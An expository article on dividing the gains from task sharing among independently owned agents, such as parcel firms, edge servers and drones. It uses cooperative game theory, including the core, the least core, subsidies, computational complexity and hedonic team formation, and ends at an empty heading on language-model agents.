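# Stable task sharing among agents with different owners and no central authority

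## The problem and the idea of a division nobody wants to leave

In task sharing among agents with different owners, machines, programs or firms that serve different parties hand jobs to one another and divide the gain. Suppose three parcel firms in one city each use software to plan their vans' rounds, and each has vans that run half empty or return with nothing on board. If the three planners could swap jobs, fewer vans would be needed to reach the same addresses. But no one can order the firms to do this, and any of them can pull out. Most of the theory about such arrangements belongs to cooperative game theory, which starts from what each group of participants could achieve together and studies how they might divide it.

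An agent here is a machine, program or firm that can do tasks, and its owner is the party whose interest it serves. A task is any piece of work that one agent can take over from another, such as a delivery, a computation or a measurement. A coalition is any group of agents that can pool tasks and resources, and the grand coalition is all of them. Owners matter because they can withdraw an agent even when it is doing its job well. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) models AI agents with different skills teaming up for tasks. It notes that its method of picking the most valuable team for each task does not make the whole system stable, because an agent, or the provider that operates it, may prefer to be in another team.

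### Why the best plan can fall apart

The firms are A, B and C, and the figures here count only the extra profit from sharing, in euros a day. A firm that works alone gains 0. A and B together would gain 70, A and C 50, B and C 40, and all three 90. If only the total mattered, all three would share, since the next best arrangement, with A and B sharing while C works alone, yields 70.

The firms still have to divide the 90. An equal split gives each firm 30, which sounds fair and is easy to explain to a board. But A and B then get 60 together, and they could get 70 by dropping C. They leave and take 35 each, and C is back at 0. The three firms end up with 20 less in total than they could have had, even though none of them made a mistake.

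A different split of the same 90 holds up. Give A 42, B 33 and C 15, and every group gets at least what it could make without the others:

| Group | Can gain by itself | Gets under (30, 30, 30) | Gets under (42, 33, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 42 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 33 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| A and B | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| A and C | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| B and C | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| All three | 90 | 90 | 90 |

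The same problem arises in freight, with costs in place of profits. Öner and Kuyzu (2021), in *Core stable coalition selection in collaborative truckload transportation procurement*, studied shippers that pool their lanes (full-truck trips from one place to another) so that a carrier can combine them into round trips with little empty driving. They point out that although one big pool never costs more than several separate ones, it may break up if some of the lanes would be cheaper to serve as a separate group, and then the low total cost is never achieved. They treat each lane as a separate player because a shipper may withdraw some of its lanes and leave the rest in.

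### What "no central authority" can mean

A court that could enforce the equal split between A and B would solve the problem. "No central authority" often means that no such court exists, but it can also mean that there is no planner or no coordinator. A method that works without one of the three may still depend on another.

Öner and Kuyzu assume a planner, a consulting company or online platform that sees everyone's data, selects the lanes and works out the charges. They don't assume it can force a shipper to stay in the pool, so they need charges that give nobody a reason to leave.

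A coordinator only runs the procedure. It collects offers, keeps the accounts and announces when a round of bargaining is over. Yet a collaboration can fail without one. *A survey on obstacles and difficulties of practical implementation of horizontal collaboration*, by Basso, D'Amours and colleagues, describes eight forest companies that agreed on a joint transport scheme with savings of up to 14.2% but never put it into practice. Three of them ran a trial, which worked for a short period because a research organisation with no stake in any of the companies took part as a neutral third party. When the companies couldn't find a new independent partner, the three-way collaboration ended. Some of them carried on in pairs, with smaller savings. A pair could exchange volumes of timber without payment, which was easier to coordinate.

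In *Distributed Task Management in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Maghsudi and van der Schaar (2018) aim to divide tasks without an enforcer who punishes those who break the deal. Their agents are devices that combine computing with physical work, such as small mobile-phone base stations, and may belong to independent parties. The goal is a self-enforcing agreement, which every agent and coalition still wants to keep when the time comes, without being compelled. Their method also needs no planner, but it relies on a process of price adjustment that goes back to the economist Léon Walras. Serrano (2007) recalls in *Cooperative Games* that Walras described this process as a story about an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply meets demand, so there still seems to be work for a coordinator.

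### The core

The value of a coalition C, written v(C), is the most its members can obtain by working together without the others. (This C stands for any coalition and has nothing to do with firm C.) With N for the grand coalition, v(N) is 90 in the parcel example. A division of the gains is in the core if it meets two conditions:

1. The payoffs of all the agents add up to v(N).
2. For every coalition C, the payoffs of its members add up to at least v(C).

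If $x_i$ is what agent $i$ receives, that is

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in C} x_i \ge v(C) \ \text{ for every } C \subseteq N.$$

When a coalition's members together receive less than v(C), they can block the division by leaving and forming their own group, which makes all of them better off. A and B block the equal split. In Öner and Kuyzu's cost version, the inequality is reversed. The charges add up to the total cost, and no group of lanes is charged more than it would cost to serve separately.

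A coalition can have a single member, so no agent does worse under a plan in the core than it would alone. A coalition can also include every agent, so there is no other plan that all of them would prefer. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025), which deals with organisations that trade data, derives both properties from core stability and treats core stability as the gold standard for a collaborative economy.

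The core is usually a range of divisions. In the parcel example, A and B must get at least 70 together, which leaves at most 20 for C. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 40 and A at most 50. Any split of the 90 that stays within these three limits and gives nobody less than 0 is in the core. A therefore gets between 30 and 50, B between 20 and 40, and C between 0 and 20. The split (42, 33, 15) is one of many that qualify, and being in the core is no reason to prefer it to the others. In some games the core is empty, so no stable division exists.

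The core also has little to do with fairness. The split (50, 40, 0) is in the core, although C adds 20 to the total and gets nothing. The Shapley value, a popular standard of fairness, pays each agent the average of what it adds to the coalitions it could join. For the three firms, that is about 36.7, 31.7 and 21.7. A and B would then get 68.3 together, slightly less than the 70 they can earn without C, so they would leave.

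Condition 2 adds up the payoffs of different agents, which makes sense only under transferable utility, the assumption that agents can pass value to one another one for one, as they can with money. Where they can't, utility is non-transferable, and a single number can't describe what a coalition can achieve. Serrano's general definition replaces the number with the set of all combinations of payoffs that the coalition's members could reach. A coalition blocks a division if that set contains a combination that is better for every member.

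Ruling out flexible payments can waste value. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) guarantees a stable arrangement by requiring an equal split inside every coalition, including any that breaks away. Under such a rule, the most a parcel firm can get is 35, so A and B pair off and C gets nothing. This result is stable but wastes 20 of the 90. Someone must also enforce the equal split, because A and C can make 50 together and would both gain from a private deal that gave A 38 and C 12.

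v(C) also rests on an assumption about the agents left outside. If A and B walk out, C might cut its prices and take some of their customers, and then the 70 depends on what C does. Serrano's account, like most of the theory, ignores such effects and assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its value. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, treated this more carefully by offering two readings of what a coalition "can achieve", roughly what it can guarantee whatever the outsiders do and what the outsiders cannot prevent, and showing that they differ. For competing firms, the assumption about outsiders is probably the weakest part of the model, since rivals usually react.

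The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth defined a "final settlement" as one that "cannot be varied by recontract within the field of competition", where to recontract is to make a new deal without the consent of one's former partners. Donald Gillies studied the same set of settlements in his 1953 Princeton thesis. Shubik (2017), a fellow student, writes in his memoir *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* that he believes Lloyd Shapley named this set the core. Aumann credits Gillies with the first explicit definition, but Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley deserves the credit for defining the core as a solution, in 1955.

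### One agent leaving, or several at once

The best-known notion of stability in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. If each firm can only stay or leave, the equal split is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that leaves alone drops from 30 to 0. The split still fails because A and B can leave together, and the Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one firm acting alone.

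Checking groups takes far more work, because three agents form 7 coalitions and twenty form more than a million. Partly for that reason, *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which concerns teams of agents built on large language models, uses a one-agent test as its main standard. An arrangement passes if no agent would rather move to another team, and under the paper's assumptions a computer can check this in reasonable time. The one-agent test is not simply a weaker version of the core, because it counts a move even when the receiving team would object. If an outsider wants to join a team whose members would lose by admitting it, the arrangement fails the test. It may well be in the core, though, because the members would not agree to the move and so no group blocks.

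The core is arguably too strict, because it assumes that any group of agents can find one another, compare notes and agree on a deal without effort. That is roughly true of three firms whose managers have each other's phone numbers. Thousands of devices, however, will never discover most of the breakaway groups they could form, so a division outside the core could last a long time. But only the agents' ignorance would protect it, and easier communication between them would gradually reduce that ignorance.

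### Stable when signed, unstable later

So far the figures 70, 50, 40 and 90 have been certain, but real firms sign contracts before they know what orders they will get. Suppose that the 70 A and B could make without C is only an average. They could make 85 on days when a trade fair fills the north of the city and 55 on ordinary days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The other figures are the same every day. The firms sign a contract for (42, 33, 15) every day. A and B are glad to sign because a certain 75 together looks better to them than an average of 70.

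Then a fair day comes, and the contract gives A and B 75 when they could have 85 by leaving C out. Nobody lied or miscalculated. The average was a good reason to sign, but A and B are now choosing between 75 and 85.

C has reason to worry about this even on ordinary days, when it adds 35 to what A and B could make and receives only 15. It accepted that because on fair days it adds 5 and still receives 15. If A and B keep the contract only when it suits them, C gives up 20 on ordinary days and never gets the extra 10 on fair days.

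Without an enforcer to hold A and B to the contract, the shares have to change with the day. If the firms receive (48, 38, 4) on fair days and (36, 28, 26) on ordinary ones, each averages what the old contract promised, and no group gains by leaving on either kind of day. But C's income now swings between 4 and 26, which a small firm with wages to pay may strongly dislike.

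## When a stable division exists, and what to do when none does

Shares that change with the day only help if each kind of day has a stable division, and some may not. Suppose that keeping three planning systems synchronized costs the parcel firms 15 a day, so that all three gain 75 instead of 90. The pairs can still gain 70 (A and B), 50 (A and C) and 40 (B and C). Sharing among all three is still the best plan, since the next best gains 70, but every division of the 75 now gives some pair a reason to leave.

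This is because each pair must get at least what it can claim, which is 70 for A and B, 50 for A and C, and 40 for B and C. These claims add up to 160, but that counts each firm twice, so the three firms need at least 80 in total, which a gain of 90 covers and a gain of 75 does not.

### The Bondareva–Shapley condition

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently turned this kind of argument into an exact test. In the test, each coalition C has a weight $\lambda_C \ge 0$, and for each agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Such weights are called balanced. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, suggests reading a weight as the share of its time that an agent spends in a coalition. With a weight of ½ on each pair, every firm spends half its time with one partner and half with the other, and together the firms earn (70 + 50 +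 40)/2 = 80.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if, for all balanced weights,

$$\sum_{C} \lambda_C\, v(C) \le v(N).$$

In other words, no part-time schedule of smaller groups may earn more than everyone working together full time.

It is easy to show that the condition is necessary. Take a division $x$ in the core. Each coalition gets at least its value, so

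$$\sum_C \lambda_C\, v(C) \;\le\; \sum_C \lambda_C \sum_{i \in C} x_i \;=\; \sum_{i \in N} x_i \sum_{C \ni i} \lambda_C \;=\; \sum_{i \in N} x_i \;=\; v(N).$$

The middle step regroups the sum by agent, and the next one uses the fact that each agent's weights add up to 1.

The other direction needs linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. One linear program finds the smallest total payment that would give every coalition, including the grand coalition, at least its value. Its dual, a partner program with the same optimal value, finds the balanced weights that make the left-hand side of the condition as large as possible. If no balanced weights make that side exceed v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition, and a stable division exists.

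With three firms there are few schedules to check. Having each pair work together half the time earns 80. Pairing A and B while C works alone earns 70, the other two ways of pairing two firms and leaving one alone earn 50 and 40, and having everyone work alone earns 0. All other schedules are mixtures of these and the grand coalition, so the threshold is 80. If the total is exactly 80, the core contains only the division (40, 30, 10). On trade-fair days, when A and B can make 85 without C, the threshold rises to 87.5, and the total of 90 exceeds it by only 2.5.

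### Task structures that always have a core

Nobody can check all the balanced weights for a hundred agents, but some kinds of task sharing have a nonempty core whatever the exact numbers.

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Formally, if D contains C and agent $i$ is in neither,

$$v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \;\le\; v(D \cup \{i\}) - v(D).$$

Suppose each parcel firm pays 30 a day for its own sorting depot, and one depot could serve any number of firms. A firm alone saves nothing, and every firm that joins an existing group saves 30.

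A stable division of a convex game can be found by lining the agents up in any order and paying each one what it adds to those ahead of it. The payments add up to v(N). By convexity, each member of any coalition C receives at least what it would add to only those members of C who are ahead of it. These minimum amounts add up to v(C), so the members together receive at least v(C) and have no reason to leave. Every order gives a core division, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. In a convex game, the division that is fair in Shapley's sense is therefore also stable, unlike in the parcel example.

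Agents can still quarrel over the order. In the depot example, the first firm in line gets 0 and all the others get 30. *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* points out that in a convex game an agent always wants to be last, so an agent that can influence the order can easily see how to cheat. Convexity is also a much stronger condition than is necessary for a core to exist. The parcel firms' game would be convex only if they gained at least 120 together.

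Assignment games have two sides, such as owners of shipments and owners of vans, and each deal pairs one member of each side. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1971 that the core of such a game is never empty. Take two shipments and two vans, with these gains from each possible pairing:

| | Van 1 | Van 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment 1 | 50 | 40 |
| Shipment 2 | 40 | 20 |

The best plan puts shipment 1 in van 2 and shipment 2 in van 1, for a total of 80. No pair has a reason to leave this plan if the owners of shipments 1 and 2 get 25 and 10, and the owners of vans 1 and 2 get 30 and 15. The plan separates shipment 1 and van 1, the pair with the highest value, so their owners might be expected to break away, but they already get 55 between them and could make only 50 by pairing up.

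With two sides, a part-time schedule never earns more than the best full-time matching, so the Bondareva–Shapley condition always holds. Without two sides, the condition can fail. If the three parcel firms could only work in pairs, they could earn at most 70, while the half-time schedule would earn 80, so the core would be empty.

In a linear production game, agents pool resources to do tasks. Each agent owns some amount of each resource, each unit of a task uses fixed amounts of resources and earns a fixed amount, and agents can do any quantity of a task, including fractions. Guillermo Owen proved in 1975 that these games always have a core, and his proof shows how to find a division in it.

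Take three edge servers, small computers placed near the people who use them, with different owners. A small job uses 1 hour of processing and 1 unit of memory and earns 5. A large job uses 2 hours and 1 unit and earns 8. Together the servers have 12 hours and 8 units, and their best plan is four jobs of each type, which earn 52. The dual of this planning problem puts a price on each resource, high enough that no job earns more than its resources cost. The cheapest such prices are 3 per hour of processing and 2 per unit of memory. Pay each owner for what it brings at these prices:

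| Server | Processing | Memory | Earns alone | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 12 | 8 | – | 52 |

No group can do better by leaving. A group that leaves still chooses from the same list of jobs, and at these prices no job earns more than the resources it uses are worth. The group therefore can't earn more than the value of its own resources, which is what it already receives. For example, P and Q could make 42 on their own, and they receive 42.

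The prices come from one calculation whose size depends on the number of resources and job types, so nobody has to examine the coalitions. The same argument works for any subset of the owners, so if one drops out, those who remain still have a stable division.

The guarantee depends on tasks being divisible, and deliveries are not. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) deals with collaborative transport in which a group's cost is that of the shortest tour through all its stops. The core of such a game can be empty, even though a joint tour never costs more than separate ones.

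### Redundant agents

In all three structures, the agents need one another in some way. Agents with overlapping skills may not need one another, and then the core is much more likely to be empty.

When returns diminish, a core division exists only if cooperation adds nothing. Diminishing returns, the reverse of convexity, mean that an agent adds at most as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. If the grand coalition forms one agent at a time, each newcomer therefore adds no more than it could earn alone, so v(N) is at most the sum of the solo values. But a core division gives every agent at least its solo value, so v(N) must also be at least that sum. Both can hold only if the two are equal, and in that case every coalition is worth just the sum of what its members earn alone.

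A stable division may not exist even if agents can only leave individually. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) gives the general rule that v(N) can be divided so that every agent gets at least its solo value if and only if the solo values add up to no more than v(N).

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* assumes diminishing returns, because AI agents such as planners, coders and checkers often duplicate one another's work. The paper notes that the theorem for convex games does not apply and leaves open whether its model has a core when skills overlap. The argument above answers that question if an empty team is worth nothing. The paper's own proof that no agent's Shapley value exceeds its solo value leads to the same answer. Since Shapley values add up to v(N), the solo values must add up to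 at least v(N).

The paper's proofs are about choosing teams. In its simulation of eight agents and 500 tasks, a simple method keeps adding the agent that contributes most and stops when another would lower the team's net value. This method achieved 99.5% of the best possible value with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The simulation included no real language models, and its agents couldn't leave their teams. The paper also doesn't show that real AI agents have diminishing returns. When certain pairs got a bonus for working together, the method's result fell as low as 66%. So good teams are easy to pick when skills overlap, but overlapping skills rule out a core. Complementary skills tend to help stability, though they make good teams harder to find.

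The core can be empty partly because of who counts as a player. If either of two identical checkers can do a job worth 10, each has a solo value of 10, and a core division would have to pay out 20. But there is only one job, so the pair is also worth just 10. If the customer is a player too, neither checker can earn anything without the customer, and the game becomes an assignment game, whose core is not empty. The only division in that core gives the customer the whole 10 and the checkers nothing, because either checker can replace the other.

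### Three remedies for an empty core

Giving up on the grand coalition and its 75 to form separate groups doesn't help the parcel firms. Suppose A and B pair up and take 35 each. C, left with nothing, offers A 40 of the 50 they could make together. B then wins A back by offering 45 of their 70 and keeping 25. C turns to B and offers 30 of their 40. A, now left out, offers B 35, which returns the firms to the original split. Each move makes both partners in the new pair better off than they were just before it.

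Separate groups help when a large coalition wastes value. Conitzer and Sandholm give several reasons why it might: coordination takes effort, planning can become disproportionately hard as agents are added, and competition law may penalise large alliances. Suppose two firms in one town can gain 50 together, two firms in a distant town can also gain 50, and a joint plan for all four yields only 90. No division of the 90 is stable, because at least one pair would get less than the 50 it could gain alone. Two separate pairs with 25 for each firm are stable, as long as a pair of firms from different towns would gain nothing by working together.

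The parcel firms could instead accept a division that some group would like to leave, but only for a small gain. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest such gain as small as possible. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) writes it as a linear program:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \quad \sum_{i \in C} x_i \ge v(C) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } C \ne N.$$

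With a total of 75, adding up the three pairs gives 2 × 75 ≥ 160 − 3ε, so ε is at least 10/3. At that minimum, A gets about 38.33, B 28.33 and C 8.33. Each pair could then gain 3.33 by leaving, or about 1.67 per firm. If a new contract and a new set of routes would cost a pair more than 3.33 a day, no pair has a financial reason to leave. Airiau also describes a version with a per-member allowance, which suits cases where the cost of leaving grows with the size of the group.

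In larger games the least core may contain many divisions. The nucleolus is the one that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

How well the least core works depends on the real cost of leaving. For firms with lawyers and staff schedules, a gain of 3.33 a day may be too small to justify leaving, but for software agents that can switch partners in milliseconds, almost any gain might be enough.

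The remaining option is for an outside party to pay the agents on condition that nobody leaves. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) define the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that gives the grand coalition a core. For the parcel firms that payment is 5, which raises the total to 80 and allows the division (40, 30, 10). The three firms together also produce 5 more than the best pair, so a sponsor who cared only about total value would break even.

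Subsidies can be much higher than that. In one example, a job is worth 90 and can be done by any of seven teams of three, drawn from seven agents. Each agent is in three teams, and any two teams share exactly one agent, so two teams can't work at once. For stability, every team must receive at least 90. Adding up the seven teams counts each agent three times, so the agents need at least 7 × 90 / 3 = 210 in total. The job provides 90 of that, and the sponsor would have to pay the other 120 a day, more than the job is worth.

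Bachrach and colleagues use larger arrangements of this type to show how large the subsidy can get. If merging two separate groups never loses value, the cost of stability is at most $(\sqrt{n} - 1)\,v(N)$ for n agents, and some games come close to that limit. For a hundred agents, the limit is nine times what they can earn together. When a coalition's value depends only on its size, the subsidy never has to exceed v(N).

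*Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) considers redundant agents in a setting where a group never does its tasks more cheaply than its members would separately. It proves that the smallest stabilising subsidy is exactly the cost of the joint plan minus the sum of the solo costs. The sponsor therefore pays for all the waste, which is rarely worth doing unless the sponsor has some other reason to want everyone in one group.

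A subsidy also brings back a central party. Bachrach and colleagues describe the payer as a central authority with an interest in stable cooperation. The payer must also be able to tell whether anyone has left. In *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, the sponsor is a local government that wants farmers to share transport. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper considers only departures by a single agent or by everyone except one. With twenty farmers, that means checking 40 groups instead of more than a million. However, the check would miss a group of five with a good reason to leave.

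### Does a stable division make the best use of the agents?

With transferable utility, a core division maximises total value as well as being stable. However the agents are split into separate groups, each group already receives at least its value under the core division. The payments add up to v(N), so no split can be worth more than v(N). A similar argument gives a minimum for the cost of stability. Bachrach and colleagues show that the subsidy must at least cover the gap between v(N) and the best that separate groups could achieve.

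The proof adds up the payoffs of different agents, and that step fails when agents can't pay one another. This is why the equal-split rule wasted 20 of the parcel firms' 90. Letting C in would give C 30 and leave A and B with 5 less each, so with payments C could give each of them 6 and all three would be better off. Without payments, stability guarantees only that no other plan is better for every agent at once.

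### How hard it is to find out

For three firms, all these questions take a few lines of arithmetic. For larger groups, the difficulty depends on how the coalitions' values are described. A list of every coalition's value for fifty agents would have more than a thousand trillion entries, so computer scientists study games that can be described briefly, such as by a network in which each link shows what two agents gain from working together.

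*On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) covers a wide range of such descriptions. Deciding whether a given division is in the core is co-NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the core is non-empty. A "no" therefore has a short proof that is easy to check, but no known method answers every case in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. For a division outside the core, the short proof is a coalition that blocks it. For an empty core, Greco and colleagues show that the proof needs at most n coalitions, where n is the number of agents. The claims of these coalitions cannot all be met from v(N), just as the claims of the three pairs cannot be met from 75. With twenty agents, twenty of the roughly one million coalitions are enough to prove the core empty, but they still have to be found.

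The problem remains hard even when each task is small. Conitzer and Sandholm studied agents that face many independent tasks, each involving only three agents and worth either 0 or 1 to any group. The Shapley value is then quick to compute, but deciding whether some coalition would gain by leaving is NP-complete. Their *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* uses a different description, which lists the values of some coalitions and assumes that merging groups never loses value. Checking a proposed division is then easy, but the paper proves that deciding whether any stable division exists is NP-complete, with or without transferable utility.

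All of these results assume that outsiders cannot affect what a coalition gets. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agents decide how much of each resource to put into each task, and each agent places its own value on getting a task done. A group considering leaving assumes that the outsiders will do whatever is worst for it. In one example, a company buys up to 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity from three power plants and pays every plant in a coalition for the coalition's whole output. In one stable outcome, the largest plant supplies all 100 gigawatt-hours and has nothing left after costs, while the other two supply nothing and are paid 100 each.

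Deciding whether an outcome of such a game is in the core is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, one level above co-NP in a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems. A proposed blocking coalition can no longer be checked quickly, because the check must cover everything the outsiders might do. Deciding whether a core exists is at least as hard and at most one level harder, but the exact level is unknown. Newman and colleagues find that the problem is somewhat easier when groups of agents have no effect on one another, because each group can look for a stable plan separately and the combined plan is also stable.

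Results of this kind concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Greco and colleagues note that both core questions can be solved quickly for networks that look roughly like trees. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, for games with a short description, a computer can quickly decide whether a given subsidy is large enough if it has a fast routine that finds, for any proposed division, how much the most dissatisfied coalition could gain by leaving.

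Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that computational hardness may protect a division outside the core, much as poor communication between agents can. This protection is weak, though, because a group can break away after one lucky guess about who its members should be, even without a method that works in every case.

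## Teams formed by agents moving from task to task

Robots and software agents often have no way to pay one another, and few compute the core before choosing partners. More simply, each agent can look at the teams it could join and move whenever it finds a better one. Whether the agents ever stop moving, and how stable their teams are when they do, depends on what the agents compare and who can object to a move.

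### Hedonic games

In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the teams it could belong to, and nobody makes payments. An agent cares only about who is in its own team. The outcome is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one team, possibly alone. The players can be humans, robots or software agents (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*).

The equal-split rule turns the parcel firms' original problem into a hedonic game, because a firm's gain then depends only on which team it is in:

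| Team | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 | 35 | – |
| A and C | 25 | – | 25 |
| B and C | – | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Each alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three notions of stability are common:

- A partition is Nash stable if no agent would rather move to another existing team or work alone. The team it wants to join has no say.
- A partition is individually stable if no agent would rather work alone or move to a team that would accept it. A team accepts a newcomer if none of its members would be worse off.
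- A partition is core stable if no group of agents could form a team that all of them prefer to their present ones.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, gave the standard definitions of Nash stability and individual stability for these games. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent wants to move to another team. It is then also individually stable, which requires only that no agent wants to move to a team that would accept it.

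Nash stability and core stability do not imply each other. Sharing among all three parcel firms is Nash stable because no firm gains by leaving alone, but it is not core stable because A and B gain by leaving together. If A and B pair up without C, the partition is core stable, because A and B are each in their best possible team and neither would leave for another. It is not Nash stable, because C would rather join them. It is still individually stable, because A and B would each drop from 35 to 30 if they let C in.

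The relevant notion of stability depends on who controls entry to a team. A parcel firm needs its partners' consent before its parcels go into their vans, so Nash stability is stricter than the firms need. A robot, however, can often join a task just by turning up.

### When no partition is stable

Some hedonic games have no core-stable partition. Suppose three agents have these rankings, where 12 means the team of agents 1 and 2:

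| | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 13 | alone | all three |
| Agent 2 | 23 | 12 | alone | all three |
| Agent 3 | 13 | 23 | alone | all three |

When agents 1 and 2 are together and agent 3 is alone, agent 2 leaves to join agent 3, which it prefers to agent 1 and which would rather have a partner than be alone. Agent 3 then leaves agent 2 for agent 1, which it prefers and which is now alone. Agent 1 then leaves agent 3 for agent 2, and the agents are back where they started. If all three are alone, any two gain by pairing up, and if all three are together, each would rather be alone. These are all the possible partitions, so none is core stable. None is Nash stable or individually stable either, because a single agent can make each of these moves without harming the partner it joins.

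The agents keep switching teams because no single ranking of the pairs fits all of them. Agent 1 prefers 12 to 13, agent 3 prefers 13 to 23, and agent 2 prefers 23 to 12. This can't happen under an equal split, since every member of a team gets the same amount. Members of the team with the highest amount per member can't do better elsewhere, so that team can be set aside and the step repeated with the remaining agents. An equal split therefore guarantees a core stable arrangement, though it can waste value.

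But an equal split doesn't guarantee Nash stability. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* gives an example in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and each gets about 0.32 if they pair up. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, but the strong one gains by leaving, so neither working alone nor pairing up is Nash stable.

Agents eventually stop moving if any two of them value working together equally. Suppose each pair of agents has a number for how well the two work together, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its numbers with its teammates. If an agent gains 3 by moving, its old and new teammates' payoffs also rise by 3 in total, so the sum of all agents' payoffs rises by 6. This sum rises with every self-interested move, and there are only finitely many partitions, so the agents must reach one where no agent can gain by moving. A quantity that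 rises with every self-interested move is called a potential. Bogomolnaia and Jackson used this argument to show that such games always have a Nash-stable partition, although some have no core-stable one.

Small changes to the payoffs can remove the guarantee. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel studied games in which an agent's payoff is the average, not the sum, of its values for its team's members. They showed that, for each of the three notions, a stable partition may not exist. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) credits Ballester with proving that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for each notion, so no quick general test is known.

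### Wireless agents and the switch rule

*Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) presents a process in which teams form one move at a time. The agents are drones or mobile base stations, and the tasks are places where data piles up, such as groups of sensors too weak to reach a distant receiver. Each team travels round its tasks in a loop, empties the queue of data at each one and sends the data to the receiver. Some agents collect the data, while others position themselves along the way as relays. A team's value depends on its mix of collectors and relays. In one simulated team, two collectors and a relay were worth 52.25, but three collectors were worth only 10.59.

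The tasks are players too, because they may belong to different owners and can ask to change teams. A team's value rises with the data it delivers and falls with the delay, and all its members, agents and tasks alike, share the value equally. The process runs as follows:

1. When its turn comes, a player works out what it would receive in each of the other teams if it joined. A task only has to ask one agent in each team.
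2. It treats any team in its history, a list of teams it has left before, as worth nothing.
3. An agent that is the only one serving its tasks stays where it is, whatever it could earn elsewhere.
4. Any other player moves to the team it likes best, provided it strictly prefers that team to its present one. Nobody in the old team or the new one can veto the move.
5. The player adds the team it has left to its history, and the next player takes its turn. The process ends when nobody wants to move.

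Saad and colleagues argue that the process must end because every move produces a partition that has not occurred before, and the number of partitions is finite. This argument has a gap because a player in the algorithm records only the teams it chose to leave, so an old partition can still come back.

Moves can cycle with two agents, X and Y, that never gain by sharing a team, and two tasks, one good and one poor. If an agent serves only the good task, it and the task get 10 each. If it serves both tasks, all three get 5, and if it serves only the poor task, both get 1. At the start, X serves the good task and Y the poor one. The poor task moves to X to get 5. The good task then moves to Y to get 10, the poor task follows, and the good task moves back to X, which restores the starting teams. The histories don't prevent another round, because the poor task never chose to leave its team with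 X and the good task; the good task left it. The good task also never chose to leave its two-member team with Y, which changed only because the poor task joined.

If each player's history recorded every team it had ever been in, the moves would eventually stop, because each move would take the player to a team that was new to it and the new teams would run out. The paper describes the history this way in one place, but not in the algorithm.

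If the process stops, Saad and colleagues prove that the partition is Nash stable, and therefore individually stable, because any player that still wanted to move would have done so. But this stability is defined by the preferences that the rule gives the players, which differ from their payoffs. For example, an agent may stay with a task that no other agent serves and earn 1 when it could earn 5 elsewhere. A player may also have to stay out of a team it once left, even if that team has become its best option. Several players could also still gain by leaving together.

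The rule that an agent must not abandon its tasks makes sense here because all the agents belong to one network operator, which wants every task served. Agents with different owners would have little reason to obey the rule. The operator's command centre learns about new tasks from their owners and tells the agents where the tasks are and how fast their data arrives. When tasks appear, disappear or move, the centre sends out new information at regular intervals and the players form teams again, with their histories cleared. The operator may also pay the teams for their performance. The method therefore still has a coordinator, which also owns the agents, although no planner decides who works with whom.

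In simulations with five agents and up to 25 tasks, the switch rule gave an average payoff at least 30.26% higher than dividing neighbouring tasks equally among the agents. With 40 tasks, the two methods did about equally well. The result also depended on the order in which the players made their moves, and in the least favourable order the switch rule did only about as well as equal division. Teams were stable only briefly when the tasks moved. With 20 tasks, a team lasted on average about 124 seconds when the tasks moved at 10 km/h and about 42 seconds at 50 km/h.

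### Language-model agents choosing teams

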